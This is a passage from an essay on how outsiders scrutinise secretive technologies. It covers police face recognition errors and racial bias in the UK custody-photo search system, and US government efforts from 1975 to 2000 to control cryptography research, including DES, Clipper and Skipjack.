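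Dividing eight wrongful arrests by those hundreds of arrests would not give an error rate either. Nobody has established that all the other arrests were right, and if a suspect accepts a plea bargain, nobody may ever have a reason to check. To calculate the rate, outsiders would need a log of all searches, the lead each one produced and the outcome of the case. Detroit has kept a log of requests since 2017, so such records are at least feasible.

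### Solved cases and human review

Clearview's main defence is that its product solves crimes. It credits the app with helping to find abducted children and identify people with dementia. In 2022, according to Biometric Update, Ton-That said that more than 3,100 American law enforcement agencies had used it. Investigators told Hill about a child abuse video in which a man appeared in the background for a few seconds. Their usual databases found nothing, but Clearview found him in the mirror of a stranger's gym selfie, and gym staff helped to identify him. A retired police chief in Indiana said the app had solved a case in 20 seconds.

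There's no reason to doubt that Clearview has helped in many investigations, although the New York police denied having used it in two cases the company had advertised. But the company and the police choose which successes to publicise, and those successes don't show how many searches produced no useful lead or pointed to the wrong person.

Ton-That has also compared his software with human witnesses, citing the Innocence Project's finding that about 70 per cent of wrongful convictions involved mistaken eyewitnesses. The exact figure is 69 per cent, and it covers only convictions overturned by DNA evidence. But face recognition doesn't necessarily replace witnesses. In Detroit it supplied the wrong suspect for a bad line-up, so the two errors reinforced each other.

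Police defend the software by saying that it only generates leads and that people make the decisions. Detroit said this after Williams's case became public (WGCU, 2020), and Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* also blames officers who ignore their duty to find other evidence. This is largely right about Williams, since the search software did roughly what its designers intended and a phone call about his alibi might have prevented the arrest.

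But it is a weak argument for relying on human review as then practised. An analyst, her supervisor, a security contractor, a detective, a sergeant, a prosecutor and a magistrate all handled the case, and none prevented the arrest. The later reviewers also had less information than the analyst, who had seen the full lists and recorded how poor the image was. When two officers questioned Williams, he held the still from the video next to his face. According to the complaint, they realised then that he was not the man in the picture.

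## Racial bias in the British police face search system

British police forces share a collection of about 19 million custody photos, which officers take of people they detain, and search it for faces from crime scenes. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that an independent laboratory had found racial bias in the search software. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, published the results in December 2025. An external audit had thus measured the fault more than a year before the public heard about it, whereas in Detroit outsiders learned what had gone wrong with a search only through a lawsuit.

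### Searching the custody photos

The photos are held on the Police National Database, which pools intelligence from all 43 forces in England and Wales and several other agencies. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the database gained a face search in 2013 and a better algorithm in 2021, and forces now run about 25,000 searches a month. An officer submits a still from a security camera, phone, doorbell or social media account. A trained operator reviews the faces the software returns and passes any convincing match to an investigator, who should look for other evidence before acting on it.

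Wilding and Milmo, in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, found that the gallery includes large numbers of people who were never charged. Any of them can turn up in a search for somebody else.

### The laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a black-box test of the software behind these searches, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, reused photos of 401 volunteers from a 2022 test for the Metropolitan Police, London's main force. The volunteers came from acting agencies and the police cadets, and had agreed to further use of their photos. For the gallery, the laboratory took about 180,000 custody photos, with about 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men. "Asian" mostly means people of Indian,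 Pakistani or Bangladeshi background.

In 3,513 searches, the volunteer also had a photo in the gallery, and the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them. In another 3,914 searches, the laboratory left the volunteer's photo out of the gallery. Any face returned in those searches was wrong, so the laboratory counted a search as a false match if any face scored above the threshold.

The table converts the laboratory's percentages into false matches per 10,000 searches for people of the named group *who have no photo in the gallery*.

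| Person searched for | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | 4 | 240 | 1,160 |
| Asian | 20 | 400 | 1,860 | 4,370 |
| Black | 60 | 550 | 2,370 | 5,100 |
| Black women | 120 | 990 | 3,850 | 7,160 |
| Black men | 0 | 40 | 620 | 2,680 |

These figures are not errors per 10,000 police searches, because many of the people the police look for are in the gallery. They also don't measure wrongful arrests, or even the number of innocent people wrongly matched, since one search can return several wrong faces.

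The news coverage used the 0.80 column, and some of its figures are imprecise. The figure of 4 for white people has an equally large standard error, as would be expected if a single volunteer produced all the errors. The test included only 60 Black women, so their figure of 990 could plausibly be anywhere from about 500 to 1,500. The laboratory found that the gaps between white people and the other two groups, and between Black women and Black men, were too large to be explained by chance. But the much-quoted ratio of about 100 to 1 between Black and white women is very rough.

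The ratio would probably be smaller in the real database too, because false matches are mostly between people of the same group and the test gallery held equal numbers from each group. In the arrest statistics that the laboratory quotes, Black women make up about 1 per cent of the six groups and white women about 13 per cent. If the 19 million custody photos follow the same pattern, a Black woman has about six times as many chances of a false match within her group as she had in the test, and a white woman has about 84 times as many. On that crude assumption, both rates go up and the gap in expected false matches falls from a hundredfold to about eightfold, which would still be a serious bias.

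A false match mostly harms the person in the gallery, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the crime scene photo. The laboratory therefore also estimated which groups would appear as the top wrong result if the police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9 per cent of those results and white men 29 per cent, although white men account for about 69 per cent of the arrests. The laboratory noted that whom the police choose to search for can affect these shares more than the algorithm's bias does.

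### The threshold the police use

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian*, Wilding and Boffey asked which threshold the police use. The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, refused to say.

Judging by the published figures, the police threshold was probably 0.80 or lower. The Home Office states that, at the police setting, the software returns the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's test, this rate was 99.0 per cent at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4 per cent at 0.85. At lower settings, false match rates rise steeply for everyone. In its summary, the Home Office says the software is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". If those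 circumstances include the ordinary setting for a national police search, I'd call that description misleading.

### Who knew about the bias, and when

Wilding and Boffey obtained internal NPCC documents that show how police leaders responded. The *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is dated 5 December. In it, the ICO's deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said the office had learned of the bias only the week before.

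| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Home Office tests of the upgraded algorithm find more false matches for women than men, and differences between racial groups | Wilding and Boffey |
| Winter 2023 | The Home Office commissions the independent test | Home Office |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the laboratory's findings; the NPCC then orders a higher threshold | Wilding and Boffey |
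| The month after the order | The NPCC goes back to the old threshold | Wilding and Boffey |
| October 2025 | The laboratory dates its final report | National Physical Laboratory |
| Late November 2025 | The ICO learns of the bias | ICO |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the report | Home Office |
| The following week | The public learns that police chiefs had known since 2024 | Wilding and Boffey |

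Wilding and Boffey don't say when the Home Office received the findings. Since the Home Office had commissioned the test, it presumably knew at least as early as the police chiefs did.

Police leaders found the results firm enough in 2024 to change a national setting, and they could have told the regulator then, in confidence if necessary. The date of the final report partly excuses the delay, because a careful laboratory may need time to check its work before publication. Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and asked the Home Office for urgent clarity.

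Other overseers, including the police inspectorate, may also have been unaware of the bias. In spring 2025 the inspectorate was encouraging forces to make fuller use of these searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, counted 252,798 retrospective searches by police in 2024, so police probably ran around 300,000 between the reversal and publication. During that time, a defence lawyer whose client had been identified through a face search could not have cited the laboratory's findings.

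The same laboratory had tested a different algorithm for the London and South Wales forces, and the police published an account of that work in April 2023, as *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) records. So neither the police nor the laboratory objected to openness in general. But while NIST publishes its own results, the Home Office ordered this test, received the report and decided when to release it. The laboratory's independence protected the measurement, but outsiders still had no right to see the results.

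### Why the police lowered the threshold again

The forces complained that the higher threshold produced too few leads. The share of searches returning at least one possible match fell from 56 per cent to 14 per cent. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. In its documents, the NPCC acknowledged that the change greatly reduced the bias but said it had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The NPCC's lead for the database said in a statement carried by the news site DESIblitz that the decision "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm. The NPCC also reissued its training and guidance, and said it was confident that these safeguards protected the public from the bias.

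The complaint is more credible than it looks from the laboratory's figures alone. In the test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than nine-tenths of the false matches and lost only 1.6 per cent of the correct ones. But the volunteers' photos were mostly sharp and well posed. A dark still from a shop camera gets a lower score even when the right person is in the gallery, so a strict threshold loses more true matches in practice. It also loses more for some groups than for others. At 0.90 the laboratory recorded no false matches, but the software missed 13 per cent of the Black volunteers' matches, against 9 per cent for white and 2 per cent for Asian volunteers.

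The share of searches producing a result fell from 56 to 14 per cent, but the police figures don't include how many of the lost leads were correct. If most pointed to the wrong person, losing them saved officers' time and spared innocent people, but if a fair number pointed to the right one, the higher threshold would have left some crimes unsolved. The police could have checked a sample of old searches to see how many of the lower-scoring matches other evidence later confirmed. Without a check like that, the drop is a measure of inconvenience. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

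Forces could also have compromised, for example by keeping the low threshold for murder and rape and using the high one for lesser crimes, much as Detroit later restricted its searches to serious offences. Even if the police were right to reverse the change, that didn't justify keeping quiet about the bias, because knowing that the software is worse at telling Black women apart wouldn't help a suspect escape a search.

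### Human checks under inspection

After publication, the Home Office and the police relied on the officers who review each match. The laboratory had not tested those officers, as its report makes clear. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, was unconvinced and said the technology had gone into use "without adequate safeguards in place". The minister Lord Hanson told peers in *Facial Recognition Technology: Safeguards Debate* (2025) that the Home Office had asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to investigate.

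By November 2025, no force had reported a wrongful arrest resulting from a database search, according to the NPCC documents. This is weak reassurance because it depends on forces recognising and reporting their own mistakes. It also does not cover people whom officers questioned and then released.

The ICO reported first, in March 2026, with *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, which describes its audits of individual forces, including retrospective searches in Leicestershire. The full report followed in August. Keaney said the audits of five forces had found some good practice but that "significant improvements are still needed", and Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* adds that compliance was worse for retrospective searches than for live cameras in the street. The ICO's recommendations did not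 change the law. It advised every force in England and Wales to use the audits to improve its handling of data and, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*, wanted clear senior oversight of the staff who use the technology.

The inspectorate's findings, published in November 2026, undermine the argument from human review more directly. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, summarises them. Officers sometimes treated a possible match almost as proof and made too few other checks. Forces did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why. Forces had also kept custody photos that they should have deleted, so those people remained in the gallery.

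The inspectors counted 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. That count may cover more systems than the NPCC's earlier figures, so the rise from 56 per cent may not be real. Even so, 74 per cent is far above the 14 per cent that the forces found intolerable.

The inspectors' findings show that the safeguard the police had cited for keeping the lower threshold was sometimes missing. The phrase "in some cases" doesn't give a rate, and the findings don't show that most officers are careless. Where forces kept no record of a search, even an inspector with full access can't find out whether it went wrong.

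### A promised law and a late replacement

The law on police face recognition had not changed by 17 November 2026. The police still worked under common law, data protection and human rights legislation, which the UK Government's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, a consultation paper from December 2025, calls a "patchwork". They also have a duty to consider how their policies affect equality, which already applied when they restored the lower threshold.

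The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, promises an independent watchdog that could, in extreme cases, ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. It also promises a legal code of practice for the police and a requirement for independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. In its formal response to the consultation, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government says only that it "intends to introduce" these powers.

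A watchdog that could inspect forces and take them to court would be a real improvement on a regulator that had to wait to be told about the bias. The testing requirement would have made less difference in this case, because the Home Office had already ordered an independent test. The announcement includes no commitment to publish the results of future tests or to show them to the watchdog by a deadline. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, told Wilding and Boffey in 2025 that meaningful oversight requires "the timely publication of relevant research". In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plan but asked which safeguards would be in the law itself and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. The Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules, had not yet gone before Parliament.

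The replacement algorithm is late as well. In December 2025 the Home Office said it had bought one and would begin operational tests in early 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it should be in use that year. According to the November 2026 announcement, forces can begin adopting it "from next year". The replacement is probably the Idemia algorithm that the laboratory tested for a new national matching service, the subject of a second Home Office *Summary* (2025). Idemia had already done well in NIST's 2019 study. Meanwhile the database was still using Cognitec software from 2020, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, although Cognitec had updated the product several times.

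The Home Office has strengthened its claims about the new algorithm. Its 2025 summary said that police could use the algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance", and in 2026 it called the algorithm "without bias". The 2025 wording is more careful, but it is a weaker assurance than it seems, because the old Cognitec software also showed no statistically significant difference in false matches at a threshold of 0.85. This was partly because a test with 401 volunteers can't detect small differences. Whether the new algorithm treats people more equally will depend on the threshold the police choose, which they have not yet disclosed.

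## American controls on cryptography research, 1975 to 2000

The US government did much of the withholding in cryptography, whereas companies did most of it in face recognition. From the mid-1970s, the government also tried to limit what university researchers published. The National Security Agency (NSA) led this effort. It breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. A good published cipher helps Americans protect their messages, but foreign governments can use it too.

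### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM to encrypt the traffic between cash machines and a central computer. IBM designed a cipher with technical advice from the NSA, and in 1977 the government adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government published the full algorithm, but IBM kept the reasons for its design secret after talks with the NSA. Many people suspected that the secrecy was meant to hide a deliberate weakness.

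DES scrambles a message in blocks of 64 bits, using a 56-bit key and 16 rounds of mixing. The suspicion centred on eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four in every round. Readers could see every entry in the tables but not why the designers had chosen it.

The explanation came from a member of the IBM team, Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. The designers had been defending the cipher against an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the victim's machine to encrypt pairs of messages, *m* and *m*′, that differ in chosen bits. The machine mixes the same key bits *k* into both, so the key cancels out of the difference between them:

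(*m* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*m*′ ⊕ *k*) = *m* ⊕ *m*′

Here ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. The attacker therefore knows the difference that enters an S-box without knowing the key. The output difference is partly predictable because some values are more common than others. For one input difference, 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs to the first S-box produce the same output difference, compared with 2 if the differences were evenly spread. The attacker can link likely steps through many rounds to predict the difference near the end, then use pairs that fit the prediction to work out parts of the key.

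The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began working on differential cryptanalysis in 1988 and published it around 1990. IBM's team had known the method by 1974 and called it the "T attack". The team had made sure that no output difference came from more than a quarter of the pairs at any S-box, and had wired the rounds together so that an attack had to pass through many S-boxes. An attack that passes through *n* S-boxes has at most about a (1/4)ⁿ chance of success. As a result, Biham and Shamir needed about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages to break the full DES cipher, which is more than 1,000 terabytes of text that the victim's machine would have to encrypt.

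The suspicion about the S-boxes was therefore wrong. Coppersmith admitted that he was not neutral, but readers could check the published tables against the design rules he disclosed, several of which outsiders had already worked out. Readers still had no way to tell whether the NSA knew of other attacks.

Keeping differential cryptanalysis secret left other ciphers vulnerable to it. FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, was among the first to be broken by the method, and its designers might have strengthened it had they known about the attack. The US government benefited from this secrecy. Coppersmith says that publishing the reasons for DES's design would have reduced the American lead over other countries in cryptography.

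Critics were right about the length of the DES key. According to a declassified NSA history cited by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford University's alumni magazine, the agency tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. The two settled on 56, which made searching every key 256 times easier than at 64. In 1979 the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, had publicly called the allegation that the agency weakened DES "totally false".

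Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford campaigned unsuccessfully against the short DES key in the 1970s. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days. Outsiders had spotted this weakness early because the key length was public, but they could not make the government change it.

### Export warnings and secrecy orders

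In 1976 Diffie and Hellman published "New Directions in Cryptography", which showed how two people could agree on a secret key over a line that others were tapping. They had used no classified material, but according to the NSA's internal history, the agency regarded the technique as classified.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers. He warned that the society and its authors might be breaking arms export law, which treated cryptography as a munition. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. Inman denied that the agency was trying to suppress research, citing a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

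Hellman had already asked the NSA which topics he should leave alone, hoping to avoid a quarrel, but its staff would not tell him. Stanford's lawyer now advised him that publishing was legal, but warned that Hellman himself could be jailed if a court disagreed. The lawyer also recommended that Hellman's two graduate students not present their own work at a conference that October. Hellman presented it for them while they stood on the stage, and the government took no action.

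Patent law gave officials stronger powers. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 let a defence agency have the Patent Office forbid an inventor to disclose an invention. In October 1977 a foundation affiliated with the University of Wisconsin applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later Davida learned of an order under which he could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he described the device to anyone but federal agents. The order gave no reason, end date or route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

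Officials could also issue a secrecy order without knowing whether the invention was still secret. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* describes one issued in January 1987 against Shamir and two colleagues, who had invented a way to prove one's identity without revealing the secret behind the proof. The US Army requested the order without realising that the inventors were Israelis working in Israel, or that they had spent the previous summer presenting the invention at conferences. American colleagues telephoned the NSA, a *New York Times* reporter started asking questions, and the government withdrew the order within two days. The NSA would not comment, but Shamir publicly thanked it for its help.

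Few inventors had that kind of support. The Patent Office was issuing about 350 new secrecy orders a year at the time, across all kinds of technology, and receiving about 50 petitions for relief. Many of the inventors who did not petition may have been defence contractors who did not want to publish. But if an inventor obeyed an unjustified order, outsiders would have had nothing to check.

### Inman's case for control

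Inman took over the NSA in the same month Meyer wrote his letter. The university research puzzled him because he thought governments and drug dealers were the only serious buyers of encryption. He travelled to California to ask the researchers about it, and they told him that businesses would soon need to protect their computers and that the government wouldn't do it for them.

He still had reasons to worry about publication. Wallerstein explains that the government feared foreign countries would adopt ciphers the NSA could not break, or would learn that their existing ones were weak. Published research might also expose American codes, which took a long time to replace. Some American equipment still in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing equipment to last until 2030. This is a serious argument, strongest against publishing research on attacks,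 because a government can't quickly replace cipher machines all over the world.

The government also had an interest in strong civilian encryption. Wallerstein notes that foreign agents might cause economic chaos by tampering with business data, so too much secrecy could harm national security. A contractor's report for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, likewise argued that vulnerable civilian systems could threaten national security.

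Inman first sought a law to restrict publication, but won little support from Congress or the Carter administration. He then called for a dialogue with universities, and in 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It had neither asked for nor received access to classified information.

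In 1981 the Public Cryptography Study Group proposed voluntary prepublication review. Authors would send papers to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The NSA could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or comply. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one and thought the weakness of private computer systems was the greater danger.

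### What the reviewers changed

In 1982, Wallerstein counted about 46 papers that researchers had submitted to the NSA. The agency saw a security problem in two and settled both cases with the authors. Landau gives 35 papers by 1982, also with changes requested in two, so her count probably ends earlier. By January 1988 the total had passed 500. The NSA would say only that it had asked for changes in "a small number", and at least one researcher had withheld a paper at its request.

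Judging by these figures, the review barely reduced what outsiders could check. But authors chose which papers to submit, and the figures leave out research that people avoided because they expected trouble. Some computer scientists told Landau that even voluntary review had a chilling effect. The NSA, by contrast, worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. The system lasted about a decade and, in Inman's account, broke down as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

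The government could stop work much earlier by controlling research funding. From 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, sent cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, who had invented the RSA cipher with Shamir, and suggested that they apply for NSA funding instead. Adleman feared that the agency would classify his work.

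The NSF funded both Adleman and Rivest. Adleman's grant required him to report any result that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided whether to classify it. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to the same wording and negotiated a different version. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts.

The NSA's internal history expresses regret that the agency had approved the NSF grant Rivest used to develop RSA. His proposal was so general that the reviewers "did not spot the threat". If they had, they might have prevented the development of one of the world's most widely used ciphers, and outsiders would have seen only an unsuccessful grant application.

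Inman later concluded that his fears had been exaggerated, because people adopted encryption more slowly than he had expected. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that in hindsight he would have wanted companies to get strong ciphers sooner. Hellman thought he had been right about the need for public cryptography, but he regretted letting his ego guide him when he should have considered the NSA's side.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

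Britain's code-breaking agency, GCHQ, kept some of the same ideas secret until December 1997. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked there, argued that people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

Cocks's method was a special case of RSA, which Rivest, Shamir and Adleman invented in 1977. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n* along with another number, *a*. To send the number *m*, the sender raises it to the power *a*, divides by *n* and transmits the remainder, *c*:

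*c* = *m*ᵃ mod *n*

The recipient recovers *m* by calculating *c*ˣ mod *n*. The secret number *x* is one for which *ax* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). If *p* is 3 and *q* is 11, then *n* is 33, and *a* = 3 and *x* = 7 work. To encrypt the message 4, the sender divides 4³ = 64 by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient divides 31⁷ by 33 and gets back the remainder 4. An eavesdropper who can factor *n* into its two primes can also find *x*. Factoring is trivial for 33 but extremely hard when the primes are large enough.

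Outsiders waited about six years for Ellis's general idea, four for Cocks's method and two for Williamson's, which Diffie and Hellman published in 1976. These delays were much shorter than the period of secrecy because other people made the same discoveries independently. The practical loss may have been smaller still, since few organisations in the early 1970s had computers that could use the methods. But these cases make secrecy look less harmful than it is, because outsiders cannot count secret inventions that nobody has reinvented.

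Secrecy also limited who could test the idea. In 1976 Williamson told colleagues he had come to doubt the whole theory because he could not prove it was secure. RSA had no such proof either, but people came to trust it because mathematicians around the world spent years trying to break it. GCHQ's method could not benefit from that testing until others had published it. Diffie and Hellman also proposed digital signatures, which show who sent a message. They do not appear in the early papers GCHQ released.

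### Five experts and a classified cipher

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls with DES. The government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative called the Clipper chip, which AT&T agreed to use. The Clinton administration announced the chip in April 1993. It encrypted calls with Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. At the start of each call it also sent a data field containing an encrypted copy of the call's key. Two agencies each held half of the chip's own key, and with a court order the police could obtain both halves and decrypt that copy.

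Critics asked why anyone should trust a secret cipher from the NSA, so the government let outside experts examine it. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) reported their conclusions in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*. The five reviewers came from a university, a national laboratory and three companies. They included Walter Tuchman, who had worked on DES at IBM, and David Maher, who was working on AT&T's Clipper telephone.

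The reviewers first met on 21 June and reported on 28 July. Skipjack's designer explained every feature to them, and NSA staff answered their questions. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, used an NSA supercomputer to run statistical tests on the cipher, with help from the agency's programmers, and analysed whether differential cryptanalysis would work against it. The reviewers did not have time for a review on the scale of the NSA's own, so they concentrated on how the agency had designed and tested the cipher. Dozens of NSA staff had tried to break it, many of them for at least a year.

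Brickell and colleagues concluded that there was no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Trying every key was not a realistic threat either. Skipjack's key is 24 bits longer than that of DES, and if the cost of computing halves every 18 months, an attacker gains one bit in that time:

24 × 1.5 years = 36 years

On that assumption, breaking Skipjack by trying every key would cost as much in 2029 as breaking DES did in 1993.

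The panel also found that Skipjack would stay secure if its design became public, so the cipher met Kerckhoffs's requirement. The government kept the design secret for other reasons. Anyone who knew it could build a compatible device without police access, and foreign experts might learn techniques that the NSA used in its most secret ciphers. These reasons were coherent, but the secrecy meant that the public had to trust five people whom the government had invited.

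### Blaze's test of the Clipper chip

The panel postponed its verdict on the rest of the system, including the field that gave the police access, because parts of it were unfinished. The first serious flaw turned up there. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recounts its discovery in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011). After he and a colleague posted a factual summary of an NSA briefing online, the agency invited him to its headquarters, gave him samples of a related device to take home, and agreed that he could publish what he found.

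Blaze did not know how Skipjack worked, so he tested which inputs the device accepted. Each chip was supposed to reject a call unless it came with a valid police access field. The check was so weak that a user could make another chip accept a field that was useless to the police. Criminals could have had the full protection of Skipjack without the wiretap access that Clipper was designed to provide.

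This black-box test worked because Blaze knew which fields the chip should reject. He also depended heavily on the goodwill of the NSA, which could have refused him the device, and of AT&T, which could have stopped him from criticising a product it was selling. Some AT&T executives objected, but the laboratory's managers defended his right to publish.

The *New York Times* reported the flaw on its front page. NIST (1994) responded that the system still met its basic objective of giving users very secure communications while allowing lawful wiretaps. NIST was right that the flaw did not let eavesdroppers listen to ordinary users, and most of those users had no reason to exploit it. But the people police wanted to wiretap were the most likely to exploit it.

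Blaze doubts that his discovery caused Clipper to fail. The chip made encryption expensive when software was making it almost free, and the stored keys would have been a tempting target for spies. Only AT&T ever built a full product around the system.

### Skipjack after publication

The government declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998, and outsiders began attacking it immediately. By the next day, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) had written *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*. After several hours' work, they could break a version with 16 of the cipher's 32 rounds faster than by trying every key. Cryptographers attack shortened versions to estimate the full cipher's safety margin, and Biham and colleagues suspected that Skipjack's was not very large.

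Biham, Biryukov and Shamir soon broke 31 rounds of Skipjack, using a method described fully in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (2005). Ordinary differential cryptanalysis looks for differences that appear unusually often, but this attack uses a difference that can never appear after 24 of the rounds. Any trial key that would make it appear must be wrong. The attacker discards most of the keys this way, then tries the rest one by one.

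The attack takes about 2⁷⁸ encryptions, which is four times faster than the 2⁸⁰ needed to try every key but still too slow to be practical. It fails on the full cipher because ruling out the wrong keys takes longer than trying them all. However, small changes to the design could make the cipher easy to break. When the researchers removed three of its 320 XOR operations, which combine bits, they could break all 32 rounds on a personal computer within seconds.

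Years of public work produced no comparable shortcut against the full cipher, so the 1993 panel was right about the question it answered. But it did not report how few rounds an attacker would have to remove before a shortcut worked. The thin margin may mean that the NSA knew exactly how many rounds it needed, or that it left little protection against better attacks. The attack on 31 rounds relied on a technique developed later, so the panel can't be blamed for missing it, but the attack on 16 rounds used methods that were already public in 1993.

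Open review also caught mistakes by the attackers. A second group had reported breaking up to 28 rounds, and in 2001 the cryptographer Louis Granboulan found faults in several of its results. If that group had reported privately to the NSA, buyers might never have heard about the attacks or the errors.

Skipjack is only one cipher, and apparently a good one. Five experts with full access correctly approved it after five weeks, but nobody knows whether they would have detected a carefully hidden weakness. They relied on the NSA's explanations, staff and computers, so their review would have been much less reassuring if the NSA had intended to deceive them.

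### Bernstein's lawsuit and the end of most controls

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption method called Snuffle. The department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, and officials then made clear for the first time that he was free to publish his academic paper, but they still wanted to control the source code.

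The government argued that it was regulating what the code did rather than the ideas in it, since anyone could load the code into a computer and encrypt messages. Bernstein replied that programmers use code to explain ideas precisely to each other, and that officials could not require people to get a licence before speaking. The government's distinction was reasonable in principle, but it was awkward to apply. Its rules let Americans export cipher code in a printed book but not on a disk, although a foreign reader could type in the printed code.

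A federal judge ruled for Bernstein in 1996, and an appeals court agreed, two to one, in May 1999. The majority objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The appeals court then withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The lawsuit therefore never produced a final ruling on whether the old controls were constitutional.

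The controls had also affected scientists who never went to court. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a report that Congress had requested from the National Research Council, notes that officials had applied the export rules to open scientific meetings inside the United States. The officials reasoned that a foreigner in the audience might take the information abroad.

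The council's committee recommended relaxing export controls gradually but not abolishing them, and opposed any law against using encryption within the United States. It accepted that wider encryption would make some investigations and intelligence work harder, but judged that the benefits outweighed this. Most of its members, unlike those of the 1981 study group, had security clearances and received secret briefings. They concluded that the public could debate cryptography policy sensibly without the classified details. This weakened the government's claim that outsiders would agree with it if they had the same information.

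New rules in January 2000 let companies export most strong encryption after a government review, and let programmers post public source code if they notified the government. By then the old limits had left weak ciphers in exported products, some of which stayed in use for many years. Blaze examined whether encryption had since crippled police wiretaps, as officials had predicted. In the latest annual figures he had, investigators encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 wiretaps, and it did not prevent them from getting the evidence in any of the six. These figures predate the spread of encrypted messaging on phones, and they do not cover foreign intelligence, which had been the NSA's main concern.

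In *NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography*, a 2022 post on the cr.yp.to blog, Bernstein, by then a well-known cryptographer, announced another lawsuit against the government. He wanted records of how NIST was choosing ciphers to withstand future quantum computers, including any NSA involvement. Many of the records behind the choice were not public, although the candidate ciphers were, as DES had been.

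## Secret ciphers weakened for export

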